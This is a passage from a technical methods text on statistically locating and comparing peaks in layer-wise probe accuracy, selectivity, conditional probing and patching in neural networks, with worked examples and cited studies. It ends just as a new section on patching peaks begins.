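Drawing items jointly for both tasks matters because shared items can move both peaks in the same direction. If a sample happens to make both peaks later, their difference $D$ hardly changes. Drawing items separately for each task would add that shared movement to the uncertainty about $D$.

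Other studies have bootstrapped differences in this way. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography* uses the bootstrap to put confidence intervals on the time between two peaks in brain recordings. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared groups of proteins by probing a 48-block network that predicts protein structures. They used the probes to find the parts of a protein that line a binding pocket, where a small molecule can attach. They resampled whole protein families instead of single proteins and computed every difference between groups within each resample.

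Near ties cause trouble here as well. Imagine that layers 10 and 15 tie exactly for task A, layers 15 and 20 tie exactly for task B, and the tasks have separate items. Layer 15 is best for both, so the null hypothesis is true. In each resample, A's peak is at 10 or 15 and B's is at 15 or 20, so $D$ is zero only when both peaks are at 15. Let $u$ and $v$ be the shares of resamples in which A and B peak there. With an exact tie, each share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the 95 per cent interval excludes zero whenever $uv$ is below 0.025. The probability of that is

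$$0.025 - 0.025\ln 0.025 \approx 0.12$$

So the bootstrap wrongly finds different peaks in 12 per cent of experiments instead of 5, and collecting more items doesn't reduce this rate.

### Two confidence sets with no layer in common

Confidence sets avoid this failure. Build a set of layers for each task at level $1 - \alpha/2$, which is 97.5 per cent for an overall error rate of 5 per cent, and reject the null hypothesis if the sets $\hat C_A$ and $\hat C_B$ share no layer. The proof takes two lines. Suppose the tasks do share a best layer, $r$. If the sets have no layer in common, $r$ must be missing from at least one of them, so

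$$P(\hat C_A \cap \hat C_B = \varnothing) \le P(r \notin \hat C_A) + P(r \notin \hat C_B) \le \frac{\alpha}{2} + \frac{\alpha}{2} = \alpha$$

The proof holds even if the tasks share items, because the first inequality doesn't depend on how the two sets are related. It requires the pointwise coverage that Kim and Ramdas aim for, and weak coverage isn't enough. If layers 12 and 13 tie for both tasks, a method with weak coverage could return only layer 12 for A and only layer 13 for B every time. Each set would be valid for its own task, but the comparison would always wrongly conclude that the tasks peak at different layers.

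Comparing two tasks' 95 per cent sets guarantees only that the error rate is at most 10 per cent. Using 97.5 per cent sets lowers that limit to 5 per cent and raises the split test's cut-off from 1.645 to 1.96. In the five-layer network, the first task's set is layers 2 to 5 at either level, so a second task could be shown to peak at a different layer only if its set contained just layer 1.

Broad peaks have to be far apart to pass this test. For the invented 32-layer profile, with 1,000 items and 6 per cent disagreement, the split test at the new cut-off typically removes only layers 7 or more away from the peak. Two tasks with this profile therefore need true peaks about 13 layers apart, or 40 per cent of the network, before their sets are likely not to overlap.

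If the tasks have separate items, it is possible to do a little better by combining the evidence at each layer. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the p-values for the hypotheses that layer $r$ is best for A and best for B. Fisher's method gives the combined p-value

$$p_r = k\,(1 - \ln k), \qquad k = p_A\,p_B$$

A layer with a p-value of 0.05 for each task is in both 97.5 per cent confidence sets, but its combined p-value is 0.017, so it can't plausibly be best for both. We reject the null hypothesis that some layer is best for both tasks if every layer has a combined p-value below 0.05. Like the split test, this test needs no correction for the number of layers. In the 32-layer example, combining the p-values reduces the required distance between the peaks from about 13 layers to about 11.

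### An interaction is not a crossover

Some studies compare only two layers. Suppose researchers fix layers 10 and 18 in advance and test each of two tasks on 1,000 separate items:

| Task | Accuracy at layer 10 | Accuracy at layer 18 | Items on which the probes disagree | Preferred layer | $z$ for the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.840 | 0.800 | 10% | 10, by 0.040 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.710 | 0.722 | 12% | 18, by 0.012 | 1.1 |

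The standard error of each gap comes from the earlier formula, $s^2 = q - \delta^2$. It is 0.0099 for A and 0.0109 for B. A task-by-layer interaction is a difference between the two gaps. Moving from layer 10 to layer 18 lowers accuracy by 0.040 for A and raises it by 0.012 for B, so

$$z = \frac{0.040 + 0.012}{\sqrt{0.0099^2 + 0.0109^2}} \approx 3.5$$

This interaction is highly significant (p ≈ 0.0004), but the data don't show that the tasks peak at different layers. Nearly all of the evidence comes from task A. B's measured accuracy is higher at layer 18, but the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from 0.9 points in favour of layer 10 to 3.3 points in favour of layer 18. If B's true accuracy is half a point higher at layer 10, both tasks are better at layer 10, and the interaction only means that A's accuracy falls more steeply.

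A claim of different peaks needs a crossover, in which A does better at layer 10 and B does better at layer 18. The test for a crossover requires both preferences to be significant:

$$\min(z_A, z_B) > 1.645$$

Here $z_A$ measures how strongly the data show that task A scores higher at layer 10 than at layer 18, and $z_B$ measures how strongly they show the reverse for task B. If there is no crossover, at least one of these advantages doesn't exist, and it will pass its own test at most 5 per cent of the time, so the overall test needs no correction for making two comparisons. In the example, $z_B$ is 1.1, so the test fails. If B's true gap is 1.2 points, the researchers would need about 5,100 task B items for an 80 per cent chance of confirming it.

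The scale of the score can also create or reverse an interaction. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 on one task and from 0.70 to 0.58 on another, the second task loses more. In log-odds, $\ln(a/(1-a))$, the first task loses more, 0.81 against 0.52. This change of scale doesn't affect a crossover or move a peak.

Researchers have to choose the layers and the direction before they look at the test data. If they use the peaks observed in the test data instead, A automatically scores at least as well at its own peak as at B's, and likewise for B, so both preferences come out too large. They can avoid this by finding the peaks on half of the items and testing the preferences on the other half.

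Two tasks can show a significant crossover and still peak at the same layer. Both could peak at layer 14, for example, with A falling off more steeply towards the later layers and B towards the earlier ones. A crossover between layers 10 and 18 shows that layer 18 isn't best for A and layer 10 isn't best for B. That is enough to choose between those two layers, but showing that the peaks differ requires ruling out every layer where both tasks could peak, as the disjoint-sets test does.

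### A weaker signal can look like a different depth

Many studies find a peak for each prompt, or each training run, and then compare the averages for two tasks. Venkatesh's comparison of good news and bad news worked this way. The problem is that noise affects the average peak differently for strong and weak signals. When the signal is strong, nearly every observed peak lies near the true one. When it is weak, many of the observed peaks are produced by noise and can lie anywhere in the network. If noise determines the peak in a share $w$ of cases and favours no part of an $L$-layer network, the average observed peak is roughly

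$$(1-w)\,\ell^* + w\,\frac{L+1}{2}$$

The second term pulls the average towards the middle of the network. Suppose two tasks in a 32-layer model both have their true peak at layer 6. With $w = 0.05$ for the stronger task and $w = 0.5$ for the weaker one, the average peaks are at layers 6.5 and 11.3. This gap of almost five layers will be statistically significant with enough prompts, and adding more only makes the p-value smaller. Plotting the individual peaks helps, because the weaker task would still have its largest cluster at layer 6, with the rest spread over the whole network. Its median would also be 6.

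Studies of timing have the same difficulty. In Rousselet's simulations of brain recordings, the true effect began at 160 milliseconds. The cluster test estimated this onset 34 milliseconds too late with 50 trials per condition and 18 milliseconds too late with 150. Rousselet points out that this bias cancels in a comparison of two groups if it is the same in both, but it may not be the same if the groups differ in signal-to-noise ratio or in the shape of their curves.

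Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found a more extreme case in artificial layer profiles. They added a signal starting at stage 20 of a 65-stage network and defined its onset as the start of the first run of three consecutive stages above a chance threshold. When the noise in neighbouring stages was strongly correlated, this rule put the onset at stage 20 for a strong signal but at stage 1 for a weak one. Requiring five consecutive stages gave the correct onset for both. Even then, the bootstrap interval ran from stage 0 to stage 22 for the weak signal, compared with 20 to 21 for the strong one.

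The disjoint-sets test is much less vulnerable to this drift, since a weak signal makes a confidence set larger instead of moving it towards the middle. Another way to reduce the drift is to average the profiles over prompts before looking for a peak. The average profile contains much less noise than a single prompt's profile, but it gives only one peak per task, so a standard error can't be calculated from the spread of peaks.

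Miller, Patterson and Ulrich solved this problem for brain recordings in 1998 with a method called the jackknife. As Kiesel, Miller and colleagues (2008) explain in *Measurement of ERP latency differences*, the researcher leaves out one of $n$ participants, averages the curves of the others, and measures the difference in timing between two conditions. After doing this for each participant in turn, the researcher runs a t-test on the $n$ differences and corrects the result:

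$$t_c = \frac{t}{n-1}$$

The correction is needed because any two of these averages share almost all their data, so the differences vary about $n-1$ times less than single participants' values would. *Why jackknifing yields good latency estimates* (2009) reports that, for steadily rising curves whose growth rates vary between people, the jackknife's error variance can be only 10 to 20 per cent of the traditional method's.

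To apply the jackknife to layers, one could leave out templates or datasets instead of participants. But it doesn't work with an argmax, because leaving out one template often changes neither peak. If all the differences between the two peaks are equal, their variance is zero and $t$ is infinite. Kiesel and colleagues generally got the best results with smoother measures, such as the time by which a curve has covered half of its area. For a layer profile, the equivalent is the depth below which half of the area above chance lies, but this measures a shift of the whole profile rather than of its peak. Liesefeld (2018), in *Estimating the Timing of Cognitive Operations With MEG/EEG Latency Measures*, also warns that including activity outside the peak pulls the estimate towards the middle of the time window. A weak task with a broad plateau would have the same problem.

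### Weakening the stronger task

A more direct check is to make the stronger task as weak as the other one and see whether its peak moves. For a task with two possible answers, this can be done by flipping a random share $f$ of the test labels. An accuracy of $a$ then becomes, on average,

$$a' = f + (1-2f)\,a$$

Flipping a random fraction $f$ of the labels shrinks every gap between layers by the same factor, $1-2f$, and leaves the true peak where it was. The noise in the gaps stays about the same, because flipping a label doesn't change whether two probes disagree on an item.

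1. Measure how far each task's accuracy at the peak rises above its accuracy at a typical layer. Suppose the rise is 8 points for task A and 3 points for task B.
2. Choose $f$ so that $1 - 2f = 3/8$, which gives $f = 0.31$.
3. Flip that share of A's test labels at random, using the same flipped labels at every layer, and record the new peak.
4. Repeat with 1,000 different random choices, and count how often A's peak moves at least as far as B's.

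Suppose task A peaks at layer 6 and task B at layer 12. If the weakened A peaks at layer 12 or later in 200 of the 1,000 rounds, the difference in strength could easily explain the result. If it does so in only 5 rounds, strength alone is unlikely to explain it. When a study compares average peaks, the check should apply the same averaging to the weakened data. If task B also has fewer test items, the check should first cut A's test items to the same number. If B's probes had less training data, the check should retrain A's probes on a smaller sample too, although that may move A's true peak.

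The check assumes that task B's profile has the same shape as A's but is less pronounced. If B's profile is broader, its peak could move more than the weakened version of A suggests.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues built a similar comparison from artificial data. Their paired data sets share the same proteins, noise and true onset, and differ only in signal strength, so any difference in measured onset must come from strength. They use the size of this difference as a benchmark, and would interpret a real difference as one of timing only if it exceeded the benchmark. They don't subtract the benchmark from real results because it depends on details of the simulation. In their protein network, all four groups were above chance from the first block, so there was no difference in onset to explain. They also measured the depth at which a profile has made 90 per cent of its gain over the first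 block. The group with the weakest signal was the latest, at block 22 compared with 14 to 17 for the others. They computed no intervals for these depths, so it is hard to say how much of that gap is reliable.

### Showing that two tasks peak at the same depth

Failing to find a difference isn't evidence that the peaks coincide, because a small or noisy experiment will usually fail to find one. To support a claim of "same depth", researchers first have to state how large a difference they would still regard as unimportant. Call this margin $M$ layers. They can then build a 97.5 per cent confidence set for each task and check the largest distance between a layer in one set and a layer in the other:

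$$\max_{a \in \hat C_A,\; b \in \hat C_B} |a - b| \le M$$

If each task has a single true peak, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that both peaks are in their sets, in which case they are at most $M$ layers apart. Suppose the sets are layers 11 to 14 for task A and layers 12 to 16 for task B. The largest distance is five layers, from 11 to 16, so the data support the claim that the peaks are within five layers of each other, but not that they are within three, even though the sets share three layers.

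This standard is hard to meet when profiles are broad. If both tasks have the invented 32-layer profile with its peak at layer 20, their sets will typically run from about layer 14 to 26, so the most we could claim is that the peaks are within 12 layers of each other. Since a difference becomes detectable only at about 13 layers, an experiment of this size often can't show either that the peaks differ or that they are close together.

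It may be more useful to ask whether one layer is good enough for both tasks. The margin is then a loss in score, $\varepsilon$, instead of a number of layers. Researchers choose a candidate layer $r$ on separate data and test, for each task and every other layer $k$, whether $k$ beats $r$ by less than $\varepsilon$. All of these tests have to succeed, so each can use the ordinary 5 per cent level. With a margin of 2 points and a standard error of 0.77 points for the difference, the tests succeed only if no layer beats $r$ by more than about 0.7 points in the observed data. They can succeed even when the scores form a plateau so broad that the peaks are impossible to locate.

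### Comparing many tasks

With ten tasks there are 45 pairs. If all ten share a peak and researchers test each pair at the 5 per cent level, they should expect up to two or three false differences. A Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs, with two confidence sets per pair, would raise the split test's cut-off to 3.26. Researchers can instead build one set per task at level $1 - \alpha/10$, which is 99.5 per cent, and use these ten sets for all the comparisons, which lowers the cut-off to 2.58. If every task has a single true peak, the probability that all ten sets contain their peaks is at least 95 per cent, and when they do, none of the 45 comparisons can produce a false difference. When layers tie, task A may share one best layer with B and another with C, so A's set has to include both, and the sets need uniform coverage.

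Researchers who use p-values instead can apply Holm's correction. For $m$ comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against $\alpha/m$, the next against $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues applied it to 18 comparisons of probe scores between groups of proteins, each made at one common layer. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in 11 comparisons, but only 9 differences remained significant after the correction. The researchers had fixed the list of 18 before seeing the results. Counting only the comparisons that looked promising would have made the correction too lenient.

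Other claims are about a trend across tasks. Jin and colleagues, for example, conclude that models grasp complex concepts in deeper layers. The sample for such a claim is the set of tasks, so nine datasets provide at most nine observations of the trend, however many items each contains. Differences in signal strength can also produce such a trend. Complex tasks often have lower accuracy and noisier peaks, which shift towards the middle of the network. If the simple tasks peak early, this shift alone can make the complex ones seem to peak later. Weakening the signal in the simple tasks, in the same way as for task A, would show how much of the trend this shift can explain.

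## Does a peak in probe accuracy show where the model does the processing?

A peak in probe accuracy shows where a property is easiest for a given kind of probe to read. It usually doesn't show where the model does the processing, since the network may have computed the property many layers earlier. This is true even when the statistical evidence is strong, for instance when the confidence sets for two tasks' peaks share no layer. Researchers have tried to locate the processing more closely by comparing a probe's accuracy with a baseline, such as its accuracy on random labels, on an untrained network or on the previous layer. These comparisons often move the peak, but different baselines can move it differently.

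### Readable is not the same as computed

Information about a property stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it. Suppose layer 6 of a 32-layer network computes whether a sentence is a question, and adds +1 along some direction if it is and −1 if it isn't. No later layer changes this signal. The rest of the stream acts as noise along the same direction, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.0 after layer 6, 0.6 after layer 14 (its lowest point) and 1.2 after layer 30. A linear probe then has an accuracy of $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, which is 84 per cent at layer 6, 95 per cent at layer 14 and 80 per cent at layer 30. Probe accuracy peaks at layer 14, even though layer 6 did all the processing.

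A rise in accuracy can't mean that a layer has added information about the input. Let $X_\ell$ be the states at all token positions after layer $\ell$, and $Y$ a property of the input. The next layer computes $X_{\ell+1}$ from $X_\ell$ alone by a fixed rule, so

$$I(X_{\ell+1}; Y) \le I(X_\ell; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another if we have unlimited computing power. This result is the data processing inequality. It means that everything a probe can find at layer 20 was already in the text.

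What a layer can do is make the information easier to use. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare this to decryption: an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, but only the plain text is much use to a reader. They therefore measure usable information, which depends on a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

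Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$ is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the family can reach given the representation $R$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without $R$. Unlike mutual information, the difference $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$ can rise from one layer to the next.

For example, suppose the state after layer 5 records whether the subject of a sentence is plural and, separately, whether the verb is. These two facts determine whether the subject and verb agree, but a linear probe for agreement can get at most three of the four combinations right, which is 75 per cent if the combinations are equally common. If layer 9 computes agreement and gives it a direction of its own, the linear probe's accuracy jumps to 100 per cent. A probe with a hidden layer could have scored 100 per cent from layer 5 onwards. The jump in the linear probe's accuracy does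 mark a real step in the processing, but only because the researcher happened to choose a probe that couldn't compute agreement itself.

The inequality applies to all positions taken together, so a single position can still gain information from other positions through attention. A probe on the last token may become more accurate at layer 18 because attention copied in a fact that an earlier layer had computed at another position.

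### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also do some of the work by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the standard check for this. They studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over, which has two layers that read the sentence in both directions. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task replaces these labels as follows:

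1. Give each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that every tag is about as common as in the real data.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" gets the tag for adjectives, it is an adjective everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on held-out text.

The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. It can't do better than chance on words that were absent from its training data. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

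$$S(\ell) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}}(\ell) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}(\ell)$$

On ELMo's first layer, probes with nearly identical accuracy turned out to have very different selectivity:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
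| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probes can memorise a random tag for almost every word, so their high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer helped a lot, but the usual remedy at the time, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the probe during training), did not.

Hewitt and Liang then compared the layers, using the linear probe. They included an untrained network of the same type that runs on ELMo's word vectors:

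| Representation | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probe accuracy for part of speech peaks at layer 1, while selectivity peaks at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and that probes there use it as a shortcut. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

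Selectivity is 5.4 points higher at layer 2 because accuracy there is 6.0 points lower on the control task and only 0.6 points lower on the real task. The gap therefore comes entirely from the control task, and it directly shows that word identity is harder to read at layer 2. The pattern also depends on the task. When the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe's selectivity was almost the same at both layers, 6.7 and 6.2.

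### Controls in recent language models

Researchers now use "selectivity" for several different comparisons, and only some of them can change which layer peaks. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied the original design to 25 models, up to Llama-3.1-8B, probing for a word's lexeme (its base form, "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). In English, the accuracy of linear probes for lexemes appeared to peak in the early layers, at 0.8 to 1.0, and fell with depth, but selectivity was close to zero at every depth. For inflection, accuracy stayed around 0.9 or above throughout, and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6.

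Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations produce most of the early lexeme accuracy. That is fair, but a word's form almost entirely determines its lexeme, so a probe can always find the lexeme by memorising forms. Low selectivity is therefore nearly unavoidable for such a property, however well the network represents it.

Other studies use random labels that a probe can't carry over to the test items. Jiang shuffled the label sequences between inputs for networks that track brackets, and the control probes stayed between 0.2415 and 0.2432 at all layers, against a baseline of 0.2423. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) also used random labels without tying them to recurring inputs. Its controls stayed near chance at every layer, and changes in selectivity between layers matched changes in accuracy to within 0.05 points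 on average over datasets. Subtracting a control accuracy that is the same at every layer can't move the peak. This kind of control can detect leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much a probe memorises about recurring words.

Subtracting the control score can raise a regression probe's score. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used probes on each layer of ten models to predict 58 human ratings and other measures of words, such as how concrete or pleasant a word is. They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of variance explained, which is negative if a probe does worse than always guessing the average. For the control, they shuffled the ratings among the words. The probe was tested on new words, so memorising the shuffled ratings didn't help, and the control $R^2$ ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Subtracting these negative values raises the probe's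 score, and raises it most at the layers where the probe overfits most.

This choice changed where the peaks were. In the five encoder models (BERT-style networks that read the whole text at once), 29.7 per cent of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network by raw $R^2$, but only 7.4 per cent were by selectivity. In the five decoders, which include Qwen3-32B, both figures were below 1 per cent. The finding that late layers are rarely best therefore holds by both measures for these decoders, but depends heavily on the correction for the encoders.

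Selectivity can also be negative even when a network represents the property. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two Pythia models at 19 points in training, with three random seeds for each probe. For the length of a word's grammatical link and its depth in the sentence's parse tree, median selectivity across layers was negative throughout training, although selectivity rose steadily. Both properties depend more on the sentence than on the word, so the probes learned random tags tied to words more easily.

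### A selectivity profile with uncertainty

The subtraction adds noise as well as information, so a selectivity peak needs its own interval. The procedure extends the bootstrap for an accuracy peak:

1. Draw $K$ sets of random control labels, ten for example. For each set, train a control probe at every layer with the same training items and settings as the real probe.
2. For each test item and layer, record whether the real probe is right and whether each of the $K$ control probes is right.
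3. Resample the test items, and use the same draw for the real and control results. If several words come from one sentence, draw whole sentences.
4. Resample the $K$ sets of control labels too, with the same draw at every layer.
5. Compute the selectivity profile, record its peak and repeat several thousand times.

If the experimenter also resamples the training items, the real and control probes both need refitting. Near ties between layers cause the same problem for selectivity as for accuracy, and the split test again avoids it. For that test, each item's score is 1 if the real probe got it right and 0 if not, minus the share of control probes that got it right. These scores average to the selectivity, so the test works unchanged, although it treats the control labels as fixed.

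Here is an invented six-layer network in which the peaks differ:

| Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.780 | 0.170 |
| 3 | **0.955** | 0.740 | 0.215 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.690 | 0.260 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.650 | **0.290** |
| 6 | 0.915 | 0.640 | 0.275 |

Accuracy peaks at layer 3 and selectivity at layer 5. Selectivity rises from one layer to the next whenever accuracy falls more on the control task than on the real task. From layer 3 to 4, control accuracy falls 5 points and real-task accuracy only half a point, so selectivity rises. From layer 5 to 6, control accuracy falls 1 point and real-task accuracy 2.5, so selectivity falls.

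Let $q_r$ be the share of items on which the real probes at two layers disagree, and $q_c$ the same share for the control probes. If the disagreements are unrelated to one another, the standard error of the difference in selectivity is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{q_r + q_c/K}{n}}$$

With 1,000 items, $q_r = 0.06$ and $q_c = 0.20$, this standard error is 0.016 for a single set of control labels, about twice the 0.0077 for accuracy alone. Layer 6 would have higher selectivity than layer 5 in about 18 per cent of experiments. Ten sets of control labels reduce the standard error to 0.0089 and that share to 5 per cent. In either case, layer 3's selectivity is 0.075 below layer 5's, which is too far for layer 3 to be the selectivity peak. The accuracy peak is less certain, since layers 2 and 4 are only half a percentage point less accurate than layer 3.

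When real accuracy is close to its ceiling at every layer, the selectivity profile is roughly an inverted control profile, so it is best to plot both accuracies and not just their difference.

### What a control task can establish

A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may be able to score well without the information the researcher thinks it is reading. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for the colour of an object scored between 0.82 and 0.99 in six language models, but control probes did equally well. A probe was counted as correct if the right answer was among its top ten, which it could probably achieve by favouring common colours. A peak in this accuracy across layers would therefore not be evidence of how the models handle colour.

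Control tasks are meant to separate what the layer offers from what the probe memorises, but they do so imperfectly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper considers the explanation that the representation itself helps with the control task, because a probe can only memorise a tag for "run" if it can recognise "run" in the state. Control accuracy therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe, which is why it varies with depth.

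*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a related objection, that control tasks don't resemble language. A real tagger has to treat "love" as a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, while in a control task the word always has the same tag. Pure memorisation is therefore the best possible strategy for the control task but not for the real one. This means selectivity is not accuracy corrected for memorisation, because a control score of 80 per cent doesn't imply that memorising accounts for 80 points of the real score.

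Belinkov objects that the network may never use a property that a probe can read, and even perfect selectivity doesn't rule this out. Testing whether the network uses the property requires an intervention such as patching or ablation.

### Untrained networks and prompt features

Another baseline is the same architecture with random weights. Probes on an untrained ELMo reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, so training added only 0.9 points at layer 1 and 0.3 at layer 2. Random weights preserve word identity quite well, and word identity is enough to predict most tags.

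Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used both kinds of check in seven models and six languages. For parts of speech, they used word-type control tasks. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle, reached a plateau in the deeper layers and dropped slightly at the end. Control tasks were awkward for recognising names because a name can span several words, so they instead trained the same probes on a version of each model with random weights and subtracted those scores from the trained model's scores, layer by layer. The gain peaked in the middle to later layers.

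They also probed for the topic of news articles. A word-type control doesn't apply to a label that belongs to a whole text, so they compared every layer with one untrained network outside the seven models. Comparing every layer with the same number can show whether a layer's score is impressive, but it can't change which layer scores highest.

The same is true of baselines that use only the prompt. Kazei compared the probes on Qwen3-1.7B with four classifiers that did not use the model's activations. They used word counts, simple features such as length and year, the subject area and the expected difficulty of the question. The probe for whether an answer would be correct, which peaked at layer 18, beat the best classifier by only 2.4 points, less than the variation between folds. The probe that separated refusals from wrong answers, which peaked at layer 28, beat the best classifier by 7.4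 points, so its peak is much better evidence of something in the model. Kazei notes that both margins slightly favour the probe, because its score is the highest from 29 layers and the baseline's is the highest from only four classifiers.

In a study of evaluation awareness, Noël found that word counts alone separate the 400 test and real-use prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, while length alone gives 0.595. A layer could therefore score highly by detecting multiple-choice wording. Noël also compares published scores with those of directions built from permuted labels, which adapts the control task to probes that have no training step.

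### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score can understate the information a layer adds. For example, a layer that records the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, such as "run" as a noun, would score worse than a baseline of plain word vectors, because most words have their usual part of speech. Yet the layer would contain exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

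Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline to the probe. They train one probe on the word vector $B$ joined to the layer's state, and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; x_\ell]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

The layer now only has to supply what $B$ lacks. The subtracted term is the same at every layer, so the peak is the layer where the combined probe does best. Its uncertainty is easier to handle than a selectivity peak's because only one set of scores varies with depth.

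When ordinary probing was used for parts of speech in ELMo, layer 1 improved on the word vectors by 0.20 bits and layer 2 by 0.16. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20, which left layer 2 still slightly behind, whereas selectivity had put it well ahead. The two studies used different text and tag sets, but selectivity and conditional probing both address the worry that probes rely on word identity, and they still rank the layers differently.

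In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer similar to BERT, ordinary probing suggests that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already present in the word vectors fades, while the information the network adds from context remains usable much deeper. Conditional probing also reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it hardly changed the pattern across layers for names and sentiment.

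### Where accuracy rises fastest

If the question is where a network works something out, the layer with the largest improvement may be a better candidate than the layer with the highest score. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, adapted conditional probing to measure this by using the previous layer as the baseline:

$$G(\ell) = \mathrm{Acc}([x_\ell; x_{\ell-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(x_{\ell-1})$$

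The states $x_{\ell-1}$ and $x_\ell$ differ only by what layer $\ell$ added, so a reliable gain in probe accuracy from the first to the second means that the layer's update made the property easier for the probe to decode. The layer may have computed the property, or its attention may have copied it from another position.

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested two pairs of tasks in which one task should come later than the other. The first pair separates words that have their most frequent part of speech from words that don't, which should need more context. The second compares finding a word's parent in the parse tree with finding its grandparent. They used seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language, and averaged ten seeds for every probe. The table gives averages over the seven models:

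| Measure | Most frequent tag | Other tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with the highest accuracy | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Layer with the highest accuracy when the probe also sees the word vector | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Layer with the largest gain over the previous one | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of the total gain from layer 1 | 24% | 35% | 20% | 16% |
| Share of the total gain from layers 1 to 3 | 76% | 77% | 67% | 61% |

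Accuracy peaks at a later layer for the less usual tags in all seven models, but the largest gain in accuracy comes at an earlier layer for these tags in four models and at the same layer in the other three. Most of the improvement on them comes from the first layer or two, as soon as the network can use context. Accuracy then rises slightly for several more layers, and these small gains determine where it peaks. Looking only at peaks would therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that the network handles unusual tags later.

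The gains matched the expected order only for parents and grandparents, and only when measured as shares. The layer with the largest gain was practically the same for both. No grouping of early layers gave the same order in all seven models, and Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that such results are not robust.

Noise may explain part of the order that did hold. Kunz and Kuhlmann compute the shares by setting negative gains to zero and adding up the rest, so a layer with no true gain still contributes, on average, 0.4 times the standard error of its measured gain. Nine late layers with no true gain and a standard error of half a point would add about 1.8 points of false gain. This would lower the early share from 100 to 92 per cent for a task with 20 points of true gain, all in the first three layers, and to 74 per cent for a task with 5 points. The task with less gain would look deeper, even though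 the true gain ends at layer 3 in both. If grandparents have the smaller total gain, some of their apparent depth could come from this.

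## Do peaks in patching and ablation agree with probe peaks, and how certain are they?

Patching and ablation can test whether the network uses the information a probe reads, but the three methods often peak at different layers. This would happen even with perfect data and a very simple mechanism.

Take the 32-layer network from the last section, in which layer 6 works out whether a sentence is a question. Suppose that it stores the result at the position of the verb, that the signal is easiest to read after layer 14, and that attention in layer 18 copies it to the last position, where the model needs it for its answer. No other layer matters. With unlimited data, the profiles would peak here:

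| Measurement | Layers with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Probe on the verb's state | 14 |
| Patch of the verb's state | 6 to 17, all tied |
| Patch of the last position's state | 18 to 32, all tied |
| Removal of one layer's contribution | 6 and 18, tied |

Patching the verb has no effect before layer 6, because its state doesn't yet contain the result, or from layer 18 onwards, because attention has already read the corrupted state. All four profiles correctly describe the same mechanism. Design choices in real experiments move the peaks further.

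### What moves a patching peak

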